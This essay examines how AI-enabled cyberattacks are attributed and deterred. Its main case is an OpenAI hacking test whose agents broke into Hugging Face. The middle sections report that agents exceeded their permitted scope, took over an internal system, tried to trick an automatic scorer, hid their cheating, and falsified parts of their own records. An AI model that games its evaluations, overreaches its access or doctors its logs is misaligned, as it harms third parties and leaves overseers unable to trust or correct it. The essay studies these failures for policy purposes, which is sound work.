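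Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but published little of its evidence. Anthropic could use its logs to identify the accounts that directed the attack and the requests made from them. Linking those accounts to a government takes other evidence, since a spy can open an account under a false name. The strategic question of who is responsible therefore remains the hardest, as Rid and Buchanan found for ordinary cyberattacks.

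When someone runs a model privately, its developer has no log of how it was used. Attackers who fear exposure can choose such a model, so developers' logs will mostly help identify attackers who are careless or who need the best models. If open-weight models catch up with the best ones, fewer attackers will have to risk being logged.

Finding no record of an attack in AI developers' logs can help identify the attacker. Suppose A and B are the only suspects and are equally likely to be responsible. A runs its own models, while B uses only hosted models, whose developers would find 90% of B's attacks in their logs. If the developers search and find nothing, the probability that B is responsible falls from 50% to about 9%, and the probability that A is responsible rises to about 91%.

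The developers also have to share what they find. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal use of their products. Lee sees no concrete countermeasures so far. An agreement to report misuse would address part of the problem, but it would not cover attackers who download a Chinese model and run it themselves.

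### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, named no culprit. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

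The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. KQED reported that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to break into another company. A defender using Bayes' rule can assign suspicion only to suspects they have thought of, and few defenders would have listed a test that had got out of control. OpenAI did not suspect itself either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

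OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate unexpected behaviour by agents in its tests. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

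Identifying the source took four days from the first disclosure and a week from the end of the break-in, while governments have often needed years to name a culprit. The speed depended on the company examining its own systems and coming forward. A company with something to hide might have said nothing, although the server name could eventually have led investigators to it.

OpenAI's first explanation of the motive was incomplete. In July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to get the solutions to their test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it,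 rather than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

Investigators of human hackers rarely get such direct evidence of intent, and Sakellariadis considered this lack a serious obstacle to deterrence. But METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it says are often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the activity. The attacking agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, which METR found in about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. A more determined agent could plant misleading evidence in its logs, as human attackers have done with false flags.

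Hugging Face used AI for its own investigation and completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

That experience is relevant to advice that Csernatoni and Pawlak published for the think tank Carnegie Europe a few days before the break-in. They warn that responsibility becomes harder to trace when a few people control many agents, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts. They want the European Union to adopt a strategy for real-time monitoring, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models.

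Monitoring, defences and AI-written security proofs work even if nobody finds the culprit. Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models also supports the advice to depend less on them. However, a model that defenders can run privately is just as useful to attackers who want to avoid leaving logs.

### Whom to threaten when nobody gave the order

Deterrence requires somebody who weighs the threat before acting. If no human chooses the attack, the defender could try to influence the AI agents or the people who build and run them.

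The agents at OpenAI believed, wrongly, that the scorer would fail them if their records showed they had cheated, so they looked for ways to hide the cheating. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which suggests that penalising individual agents might not stop a group. This was a single incident, and most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Still, it shows how a penalty for visible cheating can make the evidence worse without making the agents comply.

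American officials have turned their attention to OpenAI instead. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The Record reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though OpenAI could still have been negligent.

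In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, the security consultant Richard Werner argues that companies should be held responsible when their AI agents carry out attacks. Even if a company did not choose the attack, he argues, it is accountable for building an autonomous system, testing it with fewer restrictions, and deciding how well to contain it.

Punishing negligence can influence those decisions. A company has a financial reason to take a precaution when

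cost of the precaution < penalty × (chance of punishment without it − chance of punishment with it).

This is the basic condition for deterrence, with carelessness as the violation. Suppose a company's agents have a 10% chance each year of escaping and harming somebody, and better isolation would reduce this to 2%. Investigators trace half of such incidents, and the penalty is $100 million. If the company pays after every traced incident, isolation lowers its expected annual penalty from $5 million to $1 million, so isolation is worth up to $4 million a year to the company. If courts punish only companies that neglected isolation, it is worth up to $5 million a year, because a careful company pays nothing.

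A negligence rule therefore gives a stronger reason to take this precaution, if courts can tell careful companies from careless ones. But it gives a careful company no reason to run fewer dangerous tests, since other people bear the remaining 2% risk. Both rules also depend on attribution. If investigators traced one incident in 20, the negligence rule would make isolation worth only $500,000 to the company.

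Courts also need a standard of care. OpenAI's report describes several warnings. On 27 June, responders found agents communicating in ways nobody had intended, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. On 5 July, other responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and added protections, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have recognized at the time that those signals called for one.

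Heavy penalties could discourage companies from coming forward, just as Levi feared that threats of retaliation would stop governments from reporting stolen nuclear material. METR says it was aware while writing its report that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Leniency for prompt disclosure would help here too. Regulators could also penalise a company for failing to keep logs, whether or not anyone traces an attack to it, though this would not reach people who run agents in secret.

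Because AI agents can attack without orders, a government that did order an attack has a new excuse. It can claim that its agent acted alone. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a deliberate attack and 20 for a careless one, and the victim believes the excuse half the time. The expected penalty for a deliberate attack that the victim traces then falls from 100 to 60. The victim could prevent this by punishing both equally, but then it would treat a government that made an honest mistake as an aggressor and risk escalation. It could instead ask for the agent's records, like those METR received from OpenAI, and excuse only governments that hand them over. But as with inspections, an innocent government might refuse, and a guilty one might forge them.
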